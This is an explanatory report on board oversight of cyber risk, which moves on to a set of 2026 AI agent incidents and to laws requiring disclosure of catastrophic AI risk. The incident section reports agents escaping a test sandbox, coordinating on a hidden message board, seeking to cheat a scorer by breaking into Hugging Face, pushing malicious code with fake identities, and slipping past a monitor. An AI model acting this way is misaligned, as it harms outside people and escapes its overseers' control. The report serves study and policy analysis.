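| Home Depot | $19.5 million | – | $1.1 million, all for lawyers |
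| Target | $10 million | – | Nothing |
| SolarWinds | – | $26 million | Nothing |

(A dash means that there was no major settlement of that kind. The Equifax victims' fund overlaps with the $575 million that the company promised regulators.)

The derivative suits make up about $63 million, or 7 percent, of the $845 million in the table. No director is known to have paid any of it personally, so in that sense the suits did not hold directors to account. Sullivan's $50,000 fine may be more than all the directors in the table paid combined.

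Individual victims also received little. Equifax's settlement offered them free credit monitoring or $125 in cash, but so many chose the cash that the FTC soon warned them to expect far less.

Some boards penalized their own executives financially. In 2017, after an investigation into how Yahoo had handled the theft, its board withheld chief executive Marissa Mayer's annual bonus, and the general counsel resigned without severance pay. A board can make such a decision within months, without having to prove bad faith.

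### Did the suits change boards anyway?

A lawsuit can change how directors behave even if they win it. H2O's *Shareholder Litigation*, a chapter in an online casebook, explains that the main burden of such suits is often the disruption. Directors and managers have to answer the other side's questions under oath in depositions, which distracts them from running the business.

That doesn't fit the cyber cases very well. Judges dismissed the derivative suits over Wyndham, Home Depot, Marriott and SolarWinds before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its evidence and depositions normally happen. The directors had to deal with the suits and worry about being defendants, but insurers or the company would have covered most of their legal bills.

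Shareholders' requests for company records probably had more effect. Marriott's shareholders obtained about 3,000 pages before they sued, including board minutes and presentations. Directors who know that outsiders may later read the minutes have a reason to make sure they mention cybersecurity. Delaware weakened this pressure in March 2025 by limiting most such requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders will find it harder to obtain emails that show what managers knew and didn't pass on.

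If the suits changed boards, they most likely did so through lawyers' advice. After the Marriott ruling, The D&O Diary wrote that well-advised boards would want to be able to show they had a process for overseeing cybersecurity and responding to warnings. After the SolarWinds ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies, in a memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, to have a system for regular reports to the full board, even though SolarWinds's directors had just won without one. Lawyers have good reason to be this cautious, because a quarterly briefing costs a company almost nothing compared with a lawsuit, and lawyers gain little by advising the bare minimum.

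The timing gives this argument some support. Shareholders sued the directors of Target and Wyndham in early 2014, shortly before the 2015 CyLab survey found the jump in boards' attention. Nobody knew yet that the suits would fail, so directors may have feared them most before the judges ruled. But the breaches happened at almost the same time as the suits, so it's hard to separate their effects.

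The order of events is clearer at SolarWinds, where the board set up a technology and cybersecurity committee in early January 2021, a few weeks after it learned of the attack and ten months before the derivative suit. The directors may have expected to be sued, but the attack alone was enough reason to set up the committee.

The advice is also weak because it comes from cases in which no judge ruled on whether a company's security was good. Directors learned from these cases that they need a committee, regular briefings and minutes to prove it, but not that they need good security. Marriott's directors held all the right meetings while hackers remained in the reservation system for two years after the purchase.

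The cases may even have made boards less well informed. Security chiefs are supposed to bring directors bad news, and two of them, Brown and Sullivan, faced more serious legal trouble than any director did. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's case would discourage people from writing down weaknesses, since the agency had used such documents as evidence. Sullivan's conviction gives security chiefs a good reason to report breaches, because hiding one can lead to prison. But ordinary weaknesses are far more common than breaches, and a cautious security chief might now prefer to mention them aloud rather than in writing.

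## Which pressures mattered most, and did board attention reduce breaches?

Large breaches probably did the most to get boards to pay attention to cybersecurity. Lawsuits gave directors another reason to worry, disclosure rules made their attention more regular, and insurers pressed hardest only after most large companies' boards were already involved. It is much harder to tell whether this attention made companies more secure.

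### The order of events

No single measure covers the whole period. In the CyLab surveys, directors and executives reported whether their boards were active, while the accounting firm EY counts what the largest US companies disclose. Its *What cyber disclosures are telling shareholders in 2023* (2023) covers 75 Fortune 100 companies from 2018 to 2023. *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures*, from NACD, an association of corporate directors, gives EY's figures for 80 companies in 2025.

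| Period | Main pressures | Boards' attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2012 | First notification laws, TJX and Heartland breaches, SEC staff guidance | About a third of boards active (CyLab, 2008 and 2012) |
| 2013–2015 | Target and Home Depot breaches, suits against directors | 63% of boards active (CyLab, 2015) |
| 2016–2018 | Yahoo and Equifax breaches, New York's Part 500, SEC commissioners' guidance | 72% of companies name a responsible committee (EY, 2018) |
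| 2019–May 2023 | Ransomware, insurers' demands, SolarWinds attack, Marriott and SolarWinds rulings | 91% name a committee (EY, 2023) |
| July 2023–2025 | SEC's binding rules | 96% name a committee (NACD, 2025) |

This order rules out some explanations. Insurers made their toughest demands in 2020 and 2021, but 87 percent of the companies in EY's sample already had a committee responsible for cyber risk in 2020. Nearly all had one before the SEC adopted its binding rules. By then, three-quarters of the companies had given the duty to the audit committee, and 82 percent of those had written it into the committee's charter.

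The order of events doesn't show which pressure mattered most, because the Target and Home Depot breaches, ISS's campaign and the suits against Target's and Wyndham's directors all came within about nine months. Every large company's board could follow them in the news, so there are no unaffected boards for comparison. EY's figures don't help, because they start in 2018, after board attention had already jumped.

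The later figures have the same problem. In 2020, 49 percent of companies said something about how often managers reported to the board on cybersecurity, and by 2023, 83 percent did. Ransomware, the SolarWinds attack or the SEC's 2022 proposal of new rules could explain the rise. But in February 2021 ISS also published 11 cybersecurity factors for rating companies' governance, including how often managers reported to the board. Some companies may simply have added a sentence to their filings to get a better rating.

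### How the pressures fed one another

The notification laws required companies to tell customers about stolen data. This led lawyers to bring class actions for those customers, and companies bought insurance against the cost. Once insurers had claims to pay, they had a reason to ask companies about their security.

Legislators had also expected customers to punish careless companies directly. People who received a letter could sue or take their business elsewhere, and companies would improve their security to avoid both (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). The threat of losing customers seems to have been weak. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied a large breach at a US retailer and found no evidence that its revenue fell.

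If most customers stay after a breach, more of the pressure on companies has to come from lawsuits and regulators. Companies can insure against much of the cost of lawsuits, so insurance weakened the pressure that had led them to buy it. Insurers could have made up for this by requiring better security, but for years most of them asked only a few basic questions.

Ransomware finally made insurers stricter. Its effect didn't depend on notification laws, because a company notices when its computers stop working. The attacks cost companies and their insurers money within days, whereas a class action over stolen data could take years.

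Much followed from the notification laws, but they don't seem to have been the most important pressure. Boards barely reacted during the laws' first decade, and the Target breach would probably have come out anyway, because banks could trace the fraud. The laws made breaches a regular public event, but directors became frightened only after a few spectacular ones.

### Did the notification laws reduce breaches?

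States adopted their laws at different times, so comparing states is a better test than the timeline. Vaaler and Greenwood used data from 2005 to 2019 to compare states that had just passed a law with states that hadn't, and found no significant change in the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. Like Romanosky and colleagues, they found less identity theft in the early years, but the effect disappeared over the full period.

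They estimate that a law cut the number of breaches by about 4 percent, but the reported p-value implies a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. A useful reduction is therefore still possible, so they go too far in calling these results precisely estimated nulls, meaning that the data show there was no effect worth mentioning.

The comparison could also understate the laws' effect, for two reasons. A notification law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a company in a state without a law still had to notify its Californian customers. A law can also reveal breaches that companies would otherwise have hidden, which would offset part of any real fall in breaches. At least one comparison of individual companies found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, so the question is still open.

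The average could also hide differences between the laws. Kesari (2024) criticizes legal scholars for treating the laws as interchangeable when they differ in who must be told and who can enforce them. But Vaaler and Greenwood looked separately at laws that let residents sue over late notification, and found no reduction there either.

### Do companies with expert boards have fewer breaches?

Researchers who study boards face a problem of reverse causation. If a retailer loses its customers' data in March and appoints a former security chief to its board in June, a comparison of boards and breaches over that year will show an expert at a company that had a breach, even though the breach led to the appointment. The same problem applies to charters. A summary of research from the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* reports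 that companies were more likely to write technology oversight into their audit committees' charters if they had already had a breach.

Better oversight can also make a company look worse by uncovering more breaches. In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker studied S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013. Companies with a board technology committee, or a chief executive with expertise in information technology (IT), were more likely to detect and report breaches. The same researchers later extended the data to 2017 and, in *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, associated expert chief executives with fewer breaches. The relationship between chief executives' IT expertise and breaches changed direction between the two papers, so it is hard to give it much weight.

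#### The most detailed study

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* covers 3,811 listed US companies from 2010 to 2021, or 22,106 company-years (one company observed for one year). It counts directors as experts if they have an IT-related degree. It controls for industry, year, company size, profitability and several other factors.

Companies with more expert directors did not have significantly fewer breaches overall, or fewer attacks with malicious software. But they had fewer breaches of three kinds that depend more on employees' behavior. When the share of experts on the board was one percentage point higher, companies had 6 percent fewer breaches from phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information), 5.5 percent fewer from wrongly configured systems, and 7.5 percent fewer from unauthorized access.

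These effects are tiny in absolute terms. Companies reported phishing breaches in 0.3 percent of company-years, so a 6 percent reduction means about one fewer breach every 5,600 company-years.

Expert directors were also rare, averaging 0.1 percent of the board. If a typical board has ten members, only about 220 of the 22,106 company-years included an expert. At the average rate, fewer than one phishing breach would have occurred in those 220 company-years combined. The finding may therefore depend on whether one or two breaches happened to hit companies with an expert.

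Companies that appoint experts may also differ from others in ways the study didn't measure. To address this, the researchers assumed that a new state notification law would lead companies to appoint experts, especially in states where many were available, but would not otherwise affect breaches. They used the number of expert directors in each state after its law took effect to predict which companies would appoint one. Correcting the main comparison for that choice barely changed the results.

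This correction is weaker than it sounds. By Vaaler and Greenwood's dates, 43 of the 51 laws (50 states and the District of Columbia) took effect before 2010, when the study's data begin, so most states never went from having no law to having one during the study. The laws can also affect which breaches companies disclose, and the study counted disclosed breaches.

The study's best evidence that expert directors help comes from following companies over time. Companies tended to add expert directors in the three years after a breach, and those that had recently added them later had fewer breaches overall, although the reduction varied by type of attack. But companies usually make other changes after a breach, such as buying better software or replacing the security chief, and any of these could explain the reduction.

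#### Severity and speed

Board expertise might matter more after hackers get in. In the same study, companies with more expert directors lost fewer records, but the total cost of their breaches was not significantly lower.

Xu, Liu and Li (2023) found in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* that companies with technology committees identified breaches faster than those without. They called the result preliminary because they had not yet ruled out that well-run companies both set up such committees and find breaches sooner.

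*The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. It found that a chief executive who had worked in IT and directors with ties to technology companies each reduced the likelihood of a breach more at larger companies than at smaller ones.

### Better security or better paperwork?

The SEC's 2023 rules suddenly changed what companies said about their security. The 2018 and 2023 figures below are from EY, and the 2025 figures are from *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), which is also based on EY's research.

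| Share of Fortune 100 companies disclosing | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they rehearse their response to an attack | 3% | 16% | 58% |
| That they follow an outside security standard | 1% | 25% | 73% |

Many of America's largest companies had probably been holding rehearsals before they disclosed them, because it is hard to believe that more than 40 percent held their first within two years. EY warns that companies may do things they don't disclose. The figures show that the rules changed companies' filings, but they are weak evidence of how much security improved.

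Claims about directors' expertise deserve even more suspicion. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2024) reports that 71 percent of Fortune 100 companies said in 2024 that at least one director had cybersecurity expertise. But EY found in 2023 that most of the increase in such claims came from companies adding cyber experience to existing directors' biographies. *Inexpert Supervision* cites a stricter count that found such expertise on only 12 percent of S&P 500 boards. The two groups of companies differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

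#### Inside the boardroom

*Inexpert Supervision* is also the best evidence that much oversight is for show. It draws on 41 interviews with 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for security and 7 consultants. Boards with and without experts did much the same things, such as hearing regular reports and asking the security chief questions. But directors without expertise often asked questions like "How are we doing?" or whether a breach in the news could happen to their company. Some relied on the security chief, whose work they were supposed to check, to teach them how to oversee security.

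Most of these directors thought they were working hard to oversee cyber risk, and they followed the advice of regulators and professional groups. The researchers concluded that without expertise, such efforts were still mostly symbolic.

The study's obvious weakness is that the people saying boards need security experts were mainly security experts themselves. Only five of the directors had such expertise, and the researchers found interviewees through other interviewees. They also didn't measure whether the expert boards had fewer breaches. But more recent evidence also suggests that boards need this expertise. *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (Georgia CEO, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 95 percent of security chiefs regularly updated their boards, though most boards mainly listened. *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot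 and Madnick, 2026) argues that boards mistake complying with regulations for being secure.

The interviews also contain some evidence of real change. Security chiefs now report straight to directors, which is unusual for people who often rank one or more levels below the top executives. Some directors, mostly experts, met the security chief between board meetings or argued for a bigger security budget. That could make a difference at a company whose managers would rather spend the money elsewhere.

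#### Losses kept rising

Most measures of losses went up, though they might have fallen if boards' attention had greatly improved security. IMD's *Board Oversight of Cyber Risks and Cybersecurity* (2021) cites a count of 15 billion records exposed in 2019, almost four times as many as in 2018. Cyber insurance claims were still rising in 2025, when Niemann reported that ransomware attacks had gone up by over a third in a year.

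This doesn't prove that board attention was wasted. Companies keep more data than they used to, more of them have insurance, and ransomware has made attacks more profitable. Losses might have risen even faster if boards had ignored the subject. Companies still disclose far fewer incidents than outsiders report, according to Advisen's *Companies Ramping Up Cyber Reporting to their Boards* (2023), so nobody has a reliable count.

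The best evidence that security improved is about specific precautions. Many companies adopted multi-factor authentication when insurers began to insist on it, and better backups may be one reason Aon's US clients paid smaller ransoms in 2024. Boards may have helped by approving the spending. But a director doesn't need to understand computers to approve a precaution that the company must take to keep its insurance.

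## Have AI incidents begun to do what the breaches did?

Most boards ignored hacking until the Target breach, when directors of other large companies could picture the same thing happening to them. Several incidents at AI developers in 2026 might have had a similar effect. They involved agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no human supervision. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

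### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible.

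OpenAI was testing how good its agents were at hacking. The exercises ran in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in the supporting software and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They also took a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

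OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company studying what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

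Many of these agents had exercises that were mistakenly made impossible to solve, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they found one that would have worked for every exercise. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

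This was misalignment in the sense that nobody at OpenAI intended it. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The incident also resembled two of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The known damage was far below the law's threshold.

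METR had limited freedom to investigate. OpenAI chose the dates METR could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response were out of scope. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But METR also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

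### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes, and some agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around May 26. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

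OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board in early July or understand why it mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI knew about it. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 20, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its own systems, OpenAI connected those agents to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already changed two of the passwords and keys that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

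OpenAI then stopped the test, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the hacking. It hired the security company CrowdStrike and promised better containment, monitoring, training and incident response. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its new controls were slowing research and that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversaw the review.

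### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had an incident the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately left open and the developers' filters against hacking turned off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. In ten runs, agents had acted against real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

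In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it warned that several cases had come close and that preventing harm had depended on people being vigilant.

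Both the institute and Anthropic published longer studies of the incident on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack for the institute with a simulated internet. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. But when they gave it most of the same information and asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

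In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). When Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle or later stages, the model stopped by itself only 2 percent of the time, Tech Times UK reported in *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026).

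Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Directors who hear that test scores have improved would need to know the reason, because if the models recognized the test, the scores are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

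### Other developers, other incidents

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems in three earlier incidents, and in September it added a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. In one case the model attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

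On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access (CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). It was the third such disclosure by a developer in a few weeks.

One incident happened in ordinary use rather than in testing. Earlier in 2026, the volunteer maintainer of a popular programming tool rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic's researchers call this a real-world warning sign. The attack damaged one man's reputation, but any company might run an agent in similar conditions.

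### Comparison with the breaches

#### Victims and losses

The breaches at Target and Equifax gave tens of millions of people a personal reason to be angry with those companies. The main victim of OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, another AI company, and it was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent, and he thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a quotation that OpenAI published with its announcement. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that offers its models' hacking abilities to defenders. Customers who have to replace a bank card don't have that kind of relationship with the shop that lost the number.

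The best-known figures from the incident, 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, are also unlikely to frighten a board because they measure activity rather than loss. ISS could tell Target's shareholders how much money they had lost, but an investor in OpenAI would struggle to say what the break-in had cost.

#### Who found out

Outsiders discovered many of the large data breaches, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. But Anthropic's incidents became known because Anthropic looked for them. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found three incidents. It found the January incident only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

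These transcripts are better evidence than most breached companies have, since they record the agent's actions and much of its reasoning. But the developer usually holds the only copy, and its automatic monitors can miss things. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the malicious package case, the monitor accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was a simulation and did not flag the case.

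Outside testers can help only if they have access to the models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute still included the model in its October experiments.

#### Repetition

The AI incidents most resemble the breaches in that they happened repeatedly. Home Depot's breach came about nine months after Target's, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK institute and Meta all disclosed incidents between July 21 and August 5. The causes were also similar, since in each case an agent in a hacking test reached the open internet and targeted someone outside the test. A director of any company that builds such models can see that their company could have the next incident.

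The resemblance is weaker for directors of companies that deploy AI. A bank doesn't run hacking tests on unreleased models with the safeguards off. After its own incident, the UK institute advised organizations of all kinds to make cybersecurity a board-level responsibility. That advice is sensible, but it addresses the threat of agents attacking from outside and leaves out the risk that an agent the company itself uses might do something nobody intended.

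Published totals of AI incidents can make the trend look clearer than it is. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. Its source is a public database that relies heavily on news reports, and most of the incidents concern ordinary harms such as faked intimate images, so the rise is very weak evidence about misalignment. METR's own count is more relevant. It documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But even careful counts depend on the unit, since the British test could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions.

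#### Executives, customers and valuations

Target's and Equifax's chief executives lost their jobs after the breaches. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident deals with systems and procedures rather than who was in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after OpenAI's disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, was still taking questions from journalists at a round table, though he mostly avoided those about the attack. Executives at other AI companies were publicly demanding more details, which could embarrass OpenAI, but they had no vote on its board.

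The commercial pressure also differed from what Target faced. The model behind most of the attack had no customers to lose, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares whose price could fall. Meta does, but a fall as small as the one after a typical harmful data breach would be hard to detect in its share price. Anthropic, at least, still thought it could attract new investors, since by late October it had filed to sell shares to the public, according to Tech Times UK.

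The clearest loss came from OpenAI's own decisions to shut down a model it had paid to train and to slow its other research. That loss matters to a company racing its rivals, but managers can reduce it whenever they decide the danger has passed.

### Early warnings or false comfort?

One view is that these incidents are useful early warnings. They revealed weaknesses while the damage was still small, and the organizations involved changed their practices. The UK institute no longer gives test agents internet access by default and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents and stricter rules for its testing partners, and it has cited the incidents to argue for slowing the development of the most capable models. METR wants companies to log every such case and have independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones.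 If boards act on these findings, they could learn about misalignment with less harm than retailers suffered in learning about card theft.

The opposite view is that near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't, lead people to believe that a danger is manageable. NASA's engineers found damaged seals after several space shuttle flights that landed safely. Managers came to treat each safe landing as evidence that the seals were good enough. In January 1986 a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing seven people.

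The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a company has had 20 near misses, each with a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a disaster. It would still have had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If each near miss had been ten times less likely to become a disaster, the company would have had a 99 percent chance. Directors who know only that no disaster has happened can barely tell which of these risks their company faced.

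OpenAI's actions before the attack support this second view. Between late May and early July, its staff saw agents reach the internet, use a secret message board and take over an internal system. Each time, the staff either let the work continue or fixed the immediate problem and started again. The UK institute made a similar mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

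First explanations can also be too comforting. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning referred to the targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased toward carrying on with the task, and that it shouldn't have taken the models' statements at face value. A board that heard only the July version would have approved better network settings and done nothing more. Meta compared its model's behavior to "previously reported instances with other companies" in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The comparison was accurate, but it made a break-in by an AI model sound routine after only two weeks.

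Some people don't accept that these were near misses. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* covers the suspicion that OpenAI was promoting how powerful its models are, and notes that OpenAI had instructed the agents to behave like hackers. Security experts also pointed out that the agents might not have escaped without a flaw in the test environment. They are right about the flaw, and Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. But most disasters also depend on some ordinary mistake, and the instruction to hack a practice target doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a real company.

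The warnings have clearly changed how developers run tests, but there is less sign that they changed which models developers release. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's next model made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than two of its predecessors, but OpenAI still released it. The institute had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the released product was safer than the test result suggests. Even so, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was relying on filters to contain a tendency that had got worse.

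### Why a first catastrophe couldn't teach the same lesson

Boards learned about data breaches slowly, from many incidents that companies survived. Insurers learned about ransomware the same way, so neither group had to get it right the first time.

That kind of trial and error doesn't work for catastrophes. Other developers' boards would certainly notice the first one, but by then the harm they needed to prevent would have happened.

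One catastrophe may not be enough, either. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash happened in an industry with expert investigators and strict regulators, yet the planes kept flying, and a second one crashed less than five months later. The first crash was a far larger event than any data breach, but Boeing's managers and directors didn't draw the right conclusion from it in time.

The worst risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that its developer can't regain control of, might leave no chance to use the lesson. Even after a smaller catastrophe, the next one might have a different cause. For example, better isolation of test agents would not stop a customer from using a released model to design a pathogen.

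Directors therefore have to learn about catastrophic risk mostly from events that cause little damage, which companies find easiest to dismiss. In aviation, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and NASA has no power to punish them. METR's proposal would give AI developers something similar, but for now outside investigators need a company's invitation. OpenAI first offered METR's investigators two days on its premises, then extended this to six after they pointed out gaps in the data.

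## What must AI companies disclose about catastrophic risk, and to whom?

Much of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI chose to invite METR's investigators, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts and published what it found. Two kinds of law now limit what developers can withhold. Safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require them to tell governments, and to some extent the public, about catastrophic risks. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about anything that could seriously harm their investment, including a catastrophe.

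### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects its models from theft. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

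Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds for danger and doesn't need the state to approve them. But the company must follow the framework it has published, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Several leading developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, and the law makes it illegal to ignore them.

A model can be dangerous before its release, as OpenAI's research prototype was when it attacked Hugging Face. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are not public.

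Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
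2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed.

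New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. By November, New York had opened registration for the companies the law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that oversees these companies is part of the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the Part 500 cybersecurity rules. The department therefore has years of experience asking boards what they know about a technical risk.

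Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that takes effect on the same day. Its main addition is that large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Cyber insurers rarely made such checks. If the audits are thorough, a developer will find it harder to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it.

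California's law doesn't require directors to sign or approve the framework. It does require large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, and to pass these reports, along with the company's responses, to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A manager at a large AI developer therefore can't lawfully keep a safety researcher's complaint from the board, the way Blue Bell's managers allegedly kept the listeria tests from theirs. This only works if employees report their concerns, and they may not if they think colleagues will guess who wrote the report.

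### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives the details. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps reduce the risks, so the AI Office learns much more than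 the public does.

The code gives developers two days to file a first report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure such as a power grid, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The code is also more specific than the state laws about who is responsible. Developers must assign oversight of systemic risk, and they can assign it to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. Under the code, a developer's board could easily end up with a committee whose charter covers systemic risk, which is the first sign of a board-level risk.

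These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring tools, which mostly concern ordinary risks. The proposal didn't change the dates for systemic risk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
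|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | The same | Developers with a model above 10^25 operations on the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New York State | AI Office |
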